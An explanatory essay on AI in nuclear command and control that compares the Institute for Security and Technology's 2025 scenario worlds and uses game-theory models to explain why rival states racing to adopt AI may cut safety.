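# Military AI Arms Races and Human Control of Nuclear Forces: How Scenario Studies Compare Them

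## Nuclear command, strategic stability and arms races

A military AI arms race is a competition in which rival states rush to adopt artificial intelligence in their armed forces, each partly because it fears that the other will do so first. The stakes are highest when the race involves nuclear weapons. Software that sorts sensor data, drafts options for leaders or updates target lists could be used in almost every part of the systems a state relies on to detect an attack and order a response. A government that fears falling behind may install such software before anyone knows how it behaves in a crisis. Analysts have tried to study this problem by comparing hypothetical scenarios. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, compared a world of unchecked racing with one in which states keep AI out of critical nuclear functions and leave people in command.

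*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that let a US president make informed nuclear decisions and have others carry them out, whatever the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, air and space systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority, from NC3, the means of exercising it. The distinction matters because a government can keep AI well away from NC2 and still use a great deal of it in NC3.

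### From sensor to launch order

The public record is fullest for the United States, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows the US nuclear command chain through an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites detect a missile's exhaust within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars from Alaska to Greenland then track the missile through the middle of its flight. For decades, software has compared incoming signals with preset thresholds, such as a large thermal signature or a ballistic trajectory, and issued an alert when a signal exceeds them. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) adds that, to catch false alarms, US practice requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, so a radar or an aircraft must back up a satellite's report. Detection is also the most obvious place to use AI, which could merge the feeds from many sensors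 and tell warheads from decoys. According to Hays, the US Missile Defense Agency has already experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

Alerts go to command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Software there calculates each missile's path, likely impact point and time to target, and analysts check its output. According to Hays, an intercontinental attack would allow 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles only minutes. He thinks well-designed AI could make the warning data clearer and so allow longer discussion among more people, contrary to the common assumption that AI can only shorten the decision. However, leaders might not use the extra time to deliberate.

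Officers then hold a series of conferences over secure lines, first to assess the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates the response among the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear deterrence. The president alone decides. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on launch authority explains that military advisers may advise the president but must then transmit and carry out whatever order he or she gives. The options come from a library of prepared plans, which STRATCOM can adapt to the crisis. Command centres already have software that displays these options and their consequences. AI could also generate new options and simulate the adversary's reply, which analysts call decision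 support, or reorder the target list as intelligence changes, which they call adaptive targeting. The IST exercise examines both functions, along with strategic warning, which is the detection of threats.

If the president authorises a strike, the Pentagon centre and STRATCOM put the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes. Two authorised people must act together, and most weapons have electronic locks (permissive action links) that open only with the right command. AI might reroute messages around jamming or help to verify them. Hays points out, though, that the locks were meant to slow things down, which conflicts with using software tuned for speed.

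Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's command system as vast and inherited from the Cold War, much like the American one. They describe China's as simpler, with less old hardware to retrofit, which makes new technology easier to adopt. India and Pakistan concentrate command close to their political centres, under bodies led by their prime ministers. An argument about AI that holds for the American system may not hold for India and Pakistan, which have fewer facilities and shorter missile flight times between them.

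### Rules, classifiers and language models

A good deal of the disagreement about AI in NC3 is really disagreement about which kind of software someone has in mind.

Rule-based automation is the oldest kind. In the 1950s the US air-defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data and track aircraft. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the Air Force completed in 1961, filtered cluttered radar returns automatically, and satellites of the 1970s matched infrared signals to the signatures of missile plumes. In a deterministic system like these, an engineer writes the rule and the same input always gives the same output. A bad rule therefore fails the same way every time, but a tester can in principle trace any alert back to its cause. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, say that planners have historically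 preferred such systems for nuclear work because their reasoning is transparent and can be verified.

Machine learning replaces written rules with patterns extracted from examples. To train a classifier, engineers supply many signals labelled "launch" or "no launch", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Deep learning, which stacks many layers of these numbers, has made this very effective for images and signals. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a North American Aerospace Defense Command tool that helps operators assess threats faster by combining data from more than 300 sensors, previously held in separate systems. The method's weak point is that military training data are limited, and nobody has a recording of a real mass missile attack. A model for strategic warning would therefore have to learn from tests and simulations,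 then work correctly the first time a real attack occurred.

Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can summarise reports or draft plans. Shanahan argues that they may pose the more immediate risk because they seem so distant from nuclear weapons. An analyst might use one to summarise intelligence on a conventional matter. That summary could then become part of a wider assessment read by people who are weighing nuclear options and don't know that a model wrote some of it. Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure of any such use.

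Whether AI is already in NC3 depends on these distinctions. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes AI as already used in the sensors and early-warning components that feed NC3. Both can be right if "directly" excludes the sensors, or if the institute counts older pattern recognition as AI and Shanahan doesn't. But Shanahan's claim about intentions looks too strong. Six months earlier General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, had told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and had spoken of adopting it into the nuclear systems architecture. Saltini and colleagues go too far the other way in calling it "highly likely" that integration of cutting-edge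 AI is under way. They base this partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, but the work they describe is research and risk evaluation rather than work on command systems.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces against a rival. It has two parts, crisis stability and arms-race stability. In Thomas Schelling's classic formulation, a crisis is stable when neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels compelled to enlarge its arsenal for fear that an opponent could gain by striking first in a later crisis. The nuclear scholar James Acton treats the two as the same concern on different timescales, with minutes or days to decide in a crisis and years in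 an arms race.

Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A state that is sure of its second strike can wait out an ambiguous warning, but better tracking can quickly remove that assurance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state keeps ten submarines at sea and a rival can locate each with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. The rival's chance of finding all ten is one in ten billion. If the probability rises to 0.9, that chance rises to about 35 per cent. Even this understates the risk, since one advance in tracking would probably expose all the submarines together. This is why Shanahan singles out AI that could reliably locate submarines or mobile launchers as especially destabilising.

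Second-strike capability depends on command as well as weapons, because weapons that survive an attack are useless if the order to use them can't get through. American planners follow an "always/never" rule: weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never launch or detonate by accident or without that order. Hays gives the technical terms as positive control for the "always" and negative control for the "never". The two requirements conflict. Another lock or confirmation makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it is also one more thing that can fail when a crew has lost contact with its commanders. Conversely, automatic retaliation might guarantee a response after the leadership's death, but it could also launch weapons that nobody ordered to be used.

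### Security dilemmas and arms races

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. This can happen even when no state intends aggression. A government that improves its tracking of submarines may only want to limit the damage if deterrence fails, but its rival cannot reliably verify that motive and has to plan for its own second strike being weaker.

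Something like this is visible in current forces. Russia designed its Avangard hypersonic glide missile to defeat missile defences and, as Cortino and Murphy note, to arrive so quickly that the defender has less time to decide. The United States is spreading missile-tracking sensors across several orbits, in part because Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons threaten the few large satellites it has relied on. Each of these moves can look defensive to the government that made it.

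In an arms race, each side builds because the other builds, and both end up moving faster or further than either would have chosen alone. Some military building has other causes. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to replace fourteen older ones, and it would need new boats at some point whatever its rivals bought. With AI, a race may bring deployment forward rather than enlarge the arsenal. The temptation is then to cut back on assurance, the evidence from testing, evaluation and analysis that a system will behave acceptably in the conditions of use. Hays reports a problem of this kind with satellites. The Pentagon is deploying distributed sensor networks before anyone has settled how to certify them for nuclear use, although they may contribute to NC3.

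### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Official promises about AI and nuclear weapons are usually promises to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a system cannot act until a person has approved the action. For example, the software that composes emergency action messages produces an authenticated launch order only after a human decision.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The automatic early-warning alert is a reasonable example, though Saltini and colleagues don't use the label for it. Software issues the alert once the signals cross the threshold, and officials review it before deciding what to do next. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision. A nuclear example would be a machine that transmitted launch orders on its own after detecting explosions and losing contact with the leadership.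 The Soviet Union's Perimeter system came close to this, but by most accounts it left the last step to duty officers in a bunker.

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), which covers the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, found that all five endorse keeping humans in the loop, but that it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it. American officials do not always agree either. Cotton promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials wanted humans "in or at least on the loop". The difference matters considerably in practice. A supervisor with a few minutes to respond to an alert has a veto only if he is prepared to disbelieve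 the machine, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely.

### Scenario analysis

Nobody has observed a nuclear crisis between states with advanced AI in their command systems, and Shanahan doubts that any current model or simulation could capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. Scenario analysis is a way to reason without such evidence. The analyst picks the uncertainties that matter most, such as how reliable the technology proves and whether rivals agree on limits, and gives each a few sharply different outcomes. Combining the outcomes produces a set of possible worlds. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four worlds, while ten would give 1,024, so practitioners choose very few and discard inconsistent combinations. For each world, they then ask how governments would behave, what would go wrong and which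 policies would help. These worlds are not forecasts. They have no probabilities unless someone supplies them on separate grounds, and describing a world vividly does not make it more likely. Comparing worlds can show how an outcome depends on a choice, provided that the worlds differ in that choice and little else.

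## The four worlds of the 2025 scenario exercise

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology brought more than sixty officials, technical experts and civil-society specialists to Washington for a one-day workshop, "The Risks and Opportunities of AI in NC3: Finding Common Ground". It asked them how integrating novel AI into the world's nuclear command systems over the next five years would change strategic stability and deterrence. They worked from the institute's four-page document, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, which sets out two uncertainties, four imagined worlds and eighteen discussion questions. The document gives no outcomes, votes or probabilities, so the comparison can draw only on how the designers built the worlds and on the institute's fairly brief public remarks about the day.

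### The workshop and its ground rules

Sylvia Mishra, Christian Steins, Philip Reiner and Doug Randall designed the exercise, and Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, paid for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) gives a partial list of participants. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led STRATCOM, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave opening remarks. Other participants included Todd Sriver, director for NC3 in the Pentagon's acquisition office; Rose Gottemoeller, a former US under secretary of state for arms control; and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. Few discussions of AI and nuclear weapons bring together people who run nuclear systems and people who build AI models. However, the list includes nobody from a Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani institution,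 although the four worlds depend heavily on what those governments would do.

The scenarios were hypothetical so that participants could speak without touching on classified facts. The designers also urged them not to "fight the scenario", meaning that they should suspend disbelief within reason instead of arguing that a world could never come about. Organisers of such exercises often ask for this because a group that disputes the premises may never get to the consequences. The drawback is that the people best placed to spot an implausible world have agreed not to challenge it. Two of the questions partly make up for this. In one, participants identify the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen before 2030 for the world to emerge, and in the other, they name AI applications that the scenario has left out.

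Most of the other questions concern risks, guardrails and unintended consequences, first for the world as a whole and then separately for decision support, adaptive targeting and strategic warning. For example, participants had to consider how AI affects the ability to maintain human oversight and control escalation, and how to gain military advantage while reducing risk. The final question is what researchers most need to answer next. No question covers how likely a world is or which of the four is safest, so even a full transcript of the day might not contain those judgements.

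In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025), Mishra explained that the exercise covers only those three functions because the team expected them to use the most AI and create the most risk. That is a sensible choice for a workshop about danger, but it leaves much of NC3 unexamined. The exercise has no separate question on communications, even though Saltini and colleagues, in their primer for participants, identify routing messages under attack as a job for AI because people can't do it at machine speed.

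Saltini and colleagues also describe the three functions as a continuous cycle, in which warning feeds decision support and both feed targeting. A mistake in the warning could therefore reach the target list even if the targeting software works correctly. A rule that keeps AI out of targeting gives only limited protection if AI still supplies the warning, which matters for two of the four worlds.

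Mishra and Reiner limited the workshop to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and deliberately excluded artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. It is unclear whether that boundary held. Their own primer, which also went to participants, asks readers to consider agentic tools that plan, reason and carry out complex workflows autonomously, and such tools are hardly narrow in the ordinary sense. The exclusion probably also makes restraint look easier than it would be, because a government gives up more by refusing a very capable system than by refusing a modest one.

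### Two uncertainties and four worlds

The designers started from two "critical uncertainties": how far states integrate AI into NC3, and the state of international norms and agreements on AI, including its use in nuclear operations. The narratives of the four worlds don't quite match the four combinations of high and low values.

| | Weak or absent norms | Substantial norms |
|---|---|---|
| Much AI in NC3 | AI Arms Race | AI Stability Zone |
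| Much AI in some states, little in others | Asymmetric Instability | No scenario |
| Little AI in NC3 | No scenario | Human-Controlled Stability |

In the AI Stability Zone, states use AI widely in NC3 but under rules. AI hallucinations (confident but false outputs) have brought crises over Ukraine and Taiwan close to nuclear use, which pushes governments to cooperate. The United States and China initiate a joint declaration that every nuclear-armed state signs except North Korea and Israel, though Kim Jong Un offers similar assurances in a speech. AI then helps to detect threats, reduce false alarms and refine response options, but it may not change target lists or recommend changes to them, and only humans can authorize a launch. States check compliance partly with zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Some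 strategists in this world question whether a human in the loop will mean much when a crisis leaves little time to decide.

In Asymmetric Instability, only some states show restraint. The United States and China have "collaboratively but unilaterally" adopted caution, a puzzling phrase that presumably means parallel restraint without a binding agreement. Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have rushed AI into early warning, situational awareness and even target selection, often without robust human oversight. Their systems are easy to hack or to fool with false signals, and several have already raised false alarms. The cautious states must decide whether to hold back and risk vulnerability or to match the others and speed up the race. The narrative omits India, which is a serious gap because India would be the state most exposed to a false alarm in a Pakistani warning system, and its response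 could decide whether restraint lasted in South Asia.

The empty bottom-left corner of the table deserves more attention than it gets in the exercise. It represents a world with little AI in NC3 and few agreements, where states hold back for their own reasons. Such a world is plausible, since it resembles Shanahan's picture of 2025, in which Washington and Beijing had only a non-binding understanding that humans must keep control of nuclear launches.

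### The arms-race and human-controlled worlds compared

The two worlds that differ most in the exercise are AI Arms Race and Human-Controlled Stability. The comparison below includes force direction, which is the transmission of a leader's decision to the forces that must carry it out.

| | Arms-race world | Human-controlled world |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | AI speeds up detection, and people struggle to keep pace | Older hardware and human-run processes, though AI "enhances situational awareness" |
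| Targeting | AI analyses battlefield intelligence and updates target lists in real time by itself | People select targets, and states rule out AI for adaptive targeting |
| Decision support | AI-driven decision-making shortens the time available, with human oversight only nominal in many states | People keep full control of decisions and of high-level intelligence packages |
| Force direction | States deploy AI here too | People keep full control |
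| Logistics | Machine learning shapes readiness and deployment decisions at scale | States allow AI for logistics, maintenance, readiness and route planning |
| Norms | No agreed controls or safety standards, and no talks about them | Public commitments, declarations and reporting mechanisms, with disputed definitions and weak verification |
| Why states restrain themselves, or don't | They want strategic advantage, amid US-China competition over AI and regional conflicts | Near misses have frightened them, and they don't trust AI in high-consequence settings |
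| Route to failure | Misjudgement, deception or hacking sets off a spiral before people can intervene | Dependence on AI grows unnoticed, or less cautious rivals pull ahead |

The worlds differ most clearly in targeting. In the arms-race world, AI-enhanced adaptive targeting has become a main focus of nuclear operations, and "lawyers have figured out" how to get target packages adapted quickly. That detail is quite realistic. Legal review is one of the few steps that might have slowed the system down, and in this world it keeps pace with the software. The designers warn of false positives, missed threats and manipulation by hackers. Rival states also copy each other's offensive cyber operations, which gives them the means and a reason to corrupt each other's AI.

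Doctrinal ambiguity makes this worse. In the arms-race world, governments deliberately keep their rivals guessing about how much they have automated, and treat the uncertainty as part of deterrence. A rival that can't tell whether a person or a program will respond to its next move may well become more cautious, but it may also conclude that it has less time than it thought. The narrative emphasizes the danger and ends with the fear that nobody will fully understand how a war might begin. It includes no estimate of how often ambiguity would deter and how often it would provoke.

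The contrast is much less clear on warning. The narrative of the human-controlled world doesn't mention strategic warning by name, although it is one of the three functions that participants had to analyse. AI in this world is confined to "non-critical support functions" such as maintenance, but is also described as improving situational awareness. Yet Saltini and colleagues put situation monitoring first among the five critical functions of NC3, ahead of planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Either AI is used in a critical function even in the human-controlled world, or the scenario's designers define "critical" more narrowly than Saltini and colleagues do. Because the narrative doesn't make clear which is true, a reader can't tell whether this world is less exposed to a false alarm from an AI system.

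Both worlds also have people officially in charge. Human oversight is "still nominally in place" in the arms-race world and is the cornerstone of policy in the human-controlled world. The worlds differ in how much those people actually do, which is far harder for an outsider to observe than whether a rule exists.

### Restraint under strain

The designers call the human-controlled world "relatively stable", but much of the narrative describes how that stability could fail. It would therefore be a mistake to treat that world as a safe baseline for measuring the dangerous one.

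Governments in this world promise publicly that AI will not launch weapons, select targets or direct forces. Some of them also pursue "quiet hedging strategies" and secret research. This makes sense for a state that expects others to cheat, because having a system already tested but not installed lets the state catch up quickly. But it also gives rivals reasonable grounds for suspicion, and they can respond with hidden programmes of their own. No government has broken its promise at this point, but all of them could now abandon restraint more quickly.

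The promises are loose because each nation defines "critical function" differently. Suppose two governments both keep AI out of critical functions. One treats the software that chooses which intelligence reports reach a duty officer as critical, while the other treats it as clerical. Both can honestly claim to comply, but in the second country AI filters what the officer sees. The same problem has come up in diplomacy. According to a September 2026 article in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a shared US-Chinese definition of "meaningful human control". He wanted to stop the two countries from using the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

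Silent drift is a growing dependence on automated outputs while the official policy of human control stays unchanged. In the human-controlled world, it may already have begun in intelligence filtering or cyber defence, which seem far removed from a launch decision. Some analysts in the scenario expect it to be worst in a crisis, when an officer who would normally read all the underlying reports may have time to read only the ones the machine selects. No leader has chosen to automate anything, so there is no decision to notice or reverse. The arms-race world at least involves deliberate deployments, which a legislature or a foreign intelligence service might detect.

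The designers give this world analogue fallback systems and parallel redundancies to protect against bad machine output. These are useful because they let people compare a suspicious result with a source that doesn't depend on AI. But old equipment wears out, and a policy of restraint that relies on it will come under pressure whenever it needs replacing. Saltini and colleagues argue that the ageing American system needs modernising in any case, and they see the current programme as an opportunity to integrate AI throughout the system. In the narrative, dependence on legacy systems is a stable condition, which may be a reasonable assumption over five years but probably isn't over twenty.

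The narrative is also unclear about who is exercising restraint. It attributes the stability to "shared restraint", but in it, rivals that embrace AI more aggressively are outpacing the states that limit it. If some rivals have already gone ahead, restraint is only partly shared, and this world has begun to turn into Asymmetric Instability. The cautious states there face the choice that produces an arms race. The three worlds may be more useful as stages the same governments could pass through than as separate futures.

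The restraint also depends on near misses. In the human-controlled world, states hold back because AI misclassified events in military exercises and nearly caused real engagements, and because false-flag drone attacks during crises over Taiwan and Ukraine exposed how brittle the systems were. The rules in the AI Stability Zone result from near misses as well. Asymmetric Instability has them too, including false alarms in the states that automated fastest, but those states carry on regardless. Near misses are evidently not enough to produce restraint, and the narratives don't explain why only some states respond with it. The response may depend on whether a state blames the technology or its enemy. The five-year horizon makes this route to restraint harder, because an accident would have to happen, frighten the right governments without starting a war, and leave them time to negotiate before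 2030.

### Separating less AI from better agreements

The arms-race world has much AI and no agreed limits, while the human-controlled world has little AI and at least some agreed limits. These worlds differ on both uncertainties, so comparing them cannot show whether stability comes from using less AI or from having better agreements. If it comes from using less AI, a government could make itself and others safer by refusing to install certain systems, whatever its rivals sign. But if stability depends on agreements, that refusal might achieve little, and the effort should go into diplomacy.

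The AI Stability Zone has a high level of AI, like the arms-race world, and a set of norms, like the human-controlled world. In principle, comparing it with the arms-race world isolates the effect of agreements, and comparing it with the human-controlled world isolates the effect of using less AI.

Even then the answer is incomplete, because the fourth combination, little AI and no agreements, is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger of nuclear war scores 10 in the arms-race world, 3 in the AI Stability Zone and 2 in the human-controlled world. Starting from the arms-race world, agreements remove 7 points and cutting back AI then removes only 1 more, so diplomacy looks far more important. Now suppose the missing world scores 3. Starting again from the arms-race world, cutting back AI removes 7 points and agreements then remove only 1 more, so cutting back AI looks far more important,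 even though the three original scores haven't changed.

This happens when either measure alone would provide most of the benefit. Agreements may matter a great deal where there is dangerous software to regulate but hardly at all elsewhere. To test that possibility, the exercise would have needed a world in which every nuclear state independently distrusted AI and none had signed an agreement. Without one, it can't settle which measure a government should try first.

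The comparisons that the exercise does allow are also confounded. AI is supposedly plentiful in both the AI Stability Zone and the arms-race world, but the Stability Zone bans its use for target lists, while the arms-race world relies on it for them. The two worlds therefore differ in how much they use AI for a task that accounts for much of the danger in the arms-race narrative. One could reasonably count the ban as an agreement and credit its benefits to norms, but then agreements work partly by reducing the use of AI, and the two uncertainties are no longer separate even in principle.

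The ban also makes the Stability Zone more like the human-controlled world than their labels suggest. Both keep AI out of targeting, reserve launch decisions for people and allow AI in logistics. They differ mainly in whether they use AI in warning and decision support. This is the most useful comparison in the exercise for a government that has already ruled out automated targeting and is considering what else to rule out. In the Stability Zone, AI reduces false alarms, while in the human-controlled world, states avoid it because they think it is unreliable. Only testing can resolve this disagreement about how well AI performs.

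The political background also varies between the worlds. Cooperation in other fields supports the consensus in the Stability Zone, while the arms-race world suffers from geopolitical fragmentation, information warfare and growing regional conflicts. Governments on good terms might avoid nuclear war even without rules on AI, and governments fighting a regional war might ignore the rules they had. Some of the benefit that seems to come from agreements may therefore come from friendlier politics. A fairer test would hold the political climate constant and change only the agreement. The designers had a good reason not to do this, since strong norms between bitter enemies are hard to imagine and participants might have found such a world unbelievable.

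Asymmetric Instability shows that the average level of AI across all nuclear states is a poor measure of danger, because one recklessly deployed system could start a crisis that draws in careful governments. It also weakens the case for unilateral caution, because it assumes that aggressive states will exploit the restraint of others. They can do so only if AI gives them a real advantage, yet their systems are brittle and keep producing false alarms. If the technology is that bad, a cautious state may lose little by waiting. Whether it would is an empirical question, but the scenario is built on the assumption that waiting puts it at a disadvantage.

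### What the institute has published about the discussions

Institute for Security and Technology staff warn on the exercise's web page that the scenarios should not be taken as fact. The institute's comments on the discussions are harder to classify because they are short and mostly unattributed, and they often mix what participants said with what the staff already believed.

In the institute's account of 29 April 2025, Reiner, its chief executive, reported two "significant disconnects". Military acquisition cannot keep up with innovation, and NC3 operators are not inclined to add powerful new tools because they do not trust the tools or the quality of the data. He said that AI is nonetheless "poised to seep into" many parts of nuclear command, including warning indicators, intelligence fusion, the choice of communication paths and the development of courses of action. He added that mechanisms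 for credibility, signalling and transparency are still missing.

These remarks fit silent drift better than an arms race, because they describe operators who distrust new software and a procurement system too slow to buy it. The word "seep" also suggests a gradual change that nobody quite decides on. But Reiner was describing American institutions, and operators elsewhere may be keener or have less say. He attributed the observations to "this work", which could mean the workshop or the institute's longer project. He also helped write the scenarios, so his agreement with one of them is not independent support for it.

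The Institute for Security and Technology published three takeaways in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (December 2025). It concluded that strategic stability "hinges on human control, transparency, and shared definitions". It called for wargames designed specifically for AI in NC3, to test decision-support tools under duress. It also found that no existing framework credibly handles certifying and verifying AI in military systems, let alone in nuclear command.

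Of these conclusions, the one about human control and transparency is the weakest evidence. It largely repeats what the designers had built into the narratives, where the stable worlds have human control and norms and the unstable ones lack them. It also recombines the two uncertainties, so it doesn't help in deciding between less AI and better agreements. Participants may have reached it after a real argument, but the institute doesn't describe one. The mention of shared definitions is more informative because it matches the specific trouble over "critical function" in the human-controlled world. The call for wargames implies that a day of structured discussion could not show how people behave under pressure. The point about certification is a claim about the actual world, which anyone can check by looking for such a framework.

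The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* also lists subjects that the workshop "surfaced": technical reliability, testing, security, military doctrine, and forms of governance that balance transparency with operational secrecy. It doesn't record what anyone concluded about them. It does describe a summary report, written by Steins, on a separate workshop about crisis communications in November 2024. That workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to individuals, so confidentiality need not prevent an account of what a group thought. The Institute's online archive of NC3 work up to February 2026 has no equivalent report for the April workshop, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the archive also omits the scenario document.

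The Institute for Security and Technology has disclosed more about its survey results than about the workshop. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security experts the institute polled put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. That poll was about AI in general, so it cannot replace the answers missing from the workshop. But it shows that people at this level will give judgements that can be counted, and such judgements would have made the scenario exercise considerably more useful.

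Longview Philanthropy has since paid for a second phase, with an executive committee and four working groups on competition, global perspectives, technical development, and norms and governance. The global perspectives group includes specialists on Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which partly corrects the workshop's American viewpoint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) describes AI integration into NC3 as accelerating in several states, without giving evidence. It identifies the danger as "asymmetric adoption" between nuclear powers, which is closer to Asymmetric Instability than to a general arms race. The project held a plenary meeting of 83 participants in May 2026 and planned to deliver its final recommendations late that year. At the end of September, Cortino (2026), in *IST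 at STRATCOM*, still referred to discussions of "emerging findings".

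## Why competing states accept less safety

In the arms-race scenario, governments install software they haven't properly tested, even though a failure might harm their own citizens first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes the conditions under which cautious, well-informed governments would also do this, and what would have to change for them to stop.

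### A choice between restraint and early deployment

Suppose two rival states each have an AI tool for their nuclear command system. The tool might give an advantage, but nobody has yet shown that it works reliably. Each state decides whether to hold the tool back or deploy it now, without knowing the other's decision. The invented numbers below represent how much each state values each outcome, with State A's number first.

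| | B holds back | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A deploys early | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by deploying. If B deploys, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by deploying. Deploying is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't even need to guess what B will do. B is in the same position. Both deploy and get 1, although both would have got 3 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to wait doesn't solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it. (Repeated play with reliable detection of cheating can change this, but the table describes a single choice.)

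The result depends on deploying alone being worth more (5) than both sides holding back (3). Suppose deploying alone is worth only 2, perhaps because an unreliable tool in a nuclear command system worries its owner as well as its rival. A still does better to deploy if B deploys (1 instead of 0), but now does better to hold back if B holds back (3 instead of 2). Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both deploy.

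Which outcome the states reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and deploying is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 0.5. If being the only one to hold back is a disaster worth −8 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 0.9. Both states still prefer joint restraint, as in any stag hunt, but each will race unless it is almost certain that the other will hold back. Much of the argument about AI races is about how bad it is to be left behind.

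### How a small lead becomes a large risk

Governments can usually choose something between waiting and deploying, such as shortening a test programme by a month or dropping one of its stages. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model in which safety varies continuously. They designed it for teams racing to build the first true AI, but suggest that it also applies to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

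Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

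The simplest case to work through is the one in which everyone knows everyone's capability. Let s be the leader's safety level. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s minus the lead, so the best it can get from winning is a success probability just under s − lead. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets s(1 − e). It is therefore tempted to cut corners and overtake if

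s − lead > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > lead ÷ e. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without inviting this, so it chooses s = lead ÷ e, or 1 if the ratio is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Strictly speaking, there are other equilibria with even less safety, in which the second team takes risks that it would regret if it actually won. The formula describes the safest one.

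If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The second team could overtake and succeed with a probability just under 0.1, but losing already gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it has no reason to overtake. If the lead is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the chance of disaster is zero. Overtaking would then give the second team an expected payoff just under 0.5, compared with 0.5 for losing.

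With the small lead, the leader expects a payoff of 0.2 and the second team 0.1. If both had taken full precautions, the same team would have won and they would have got 1 and 0.5. But the second team could then cut its safety to just under 0.9, win, and get almost 0.9. The leader would see that coming and cut its own safety, and the cuts would continue until safety reached 0.2. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. The teams reach an 80 per cent risk through small cuts in response to each other, without either deciding to run a risk that large.

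Enmity matters as much as the lead, because safety depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity. At a lead of 0.1, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The number of teams matters because the average gap between the best two shrinks as teams are added, from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. Finally, when μ is large, differences in ability far outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety, so teams have little reason to skimp.

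### Why more information can make things worse

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, not even their own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
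| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

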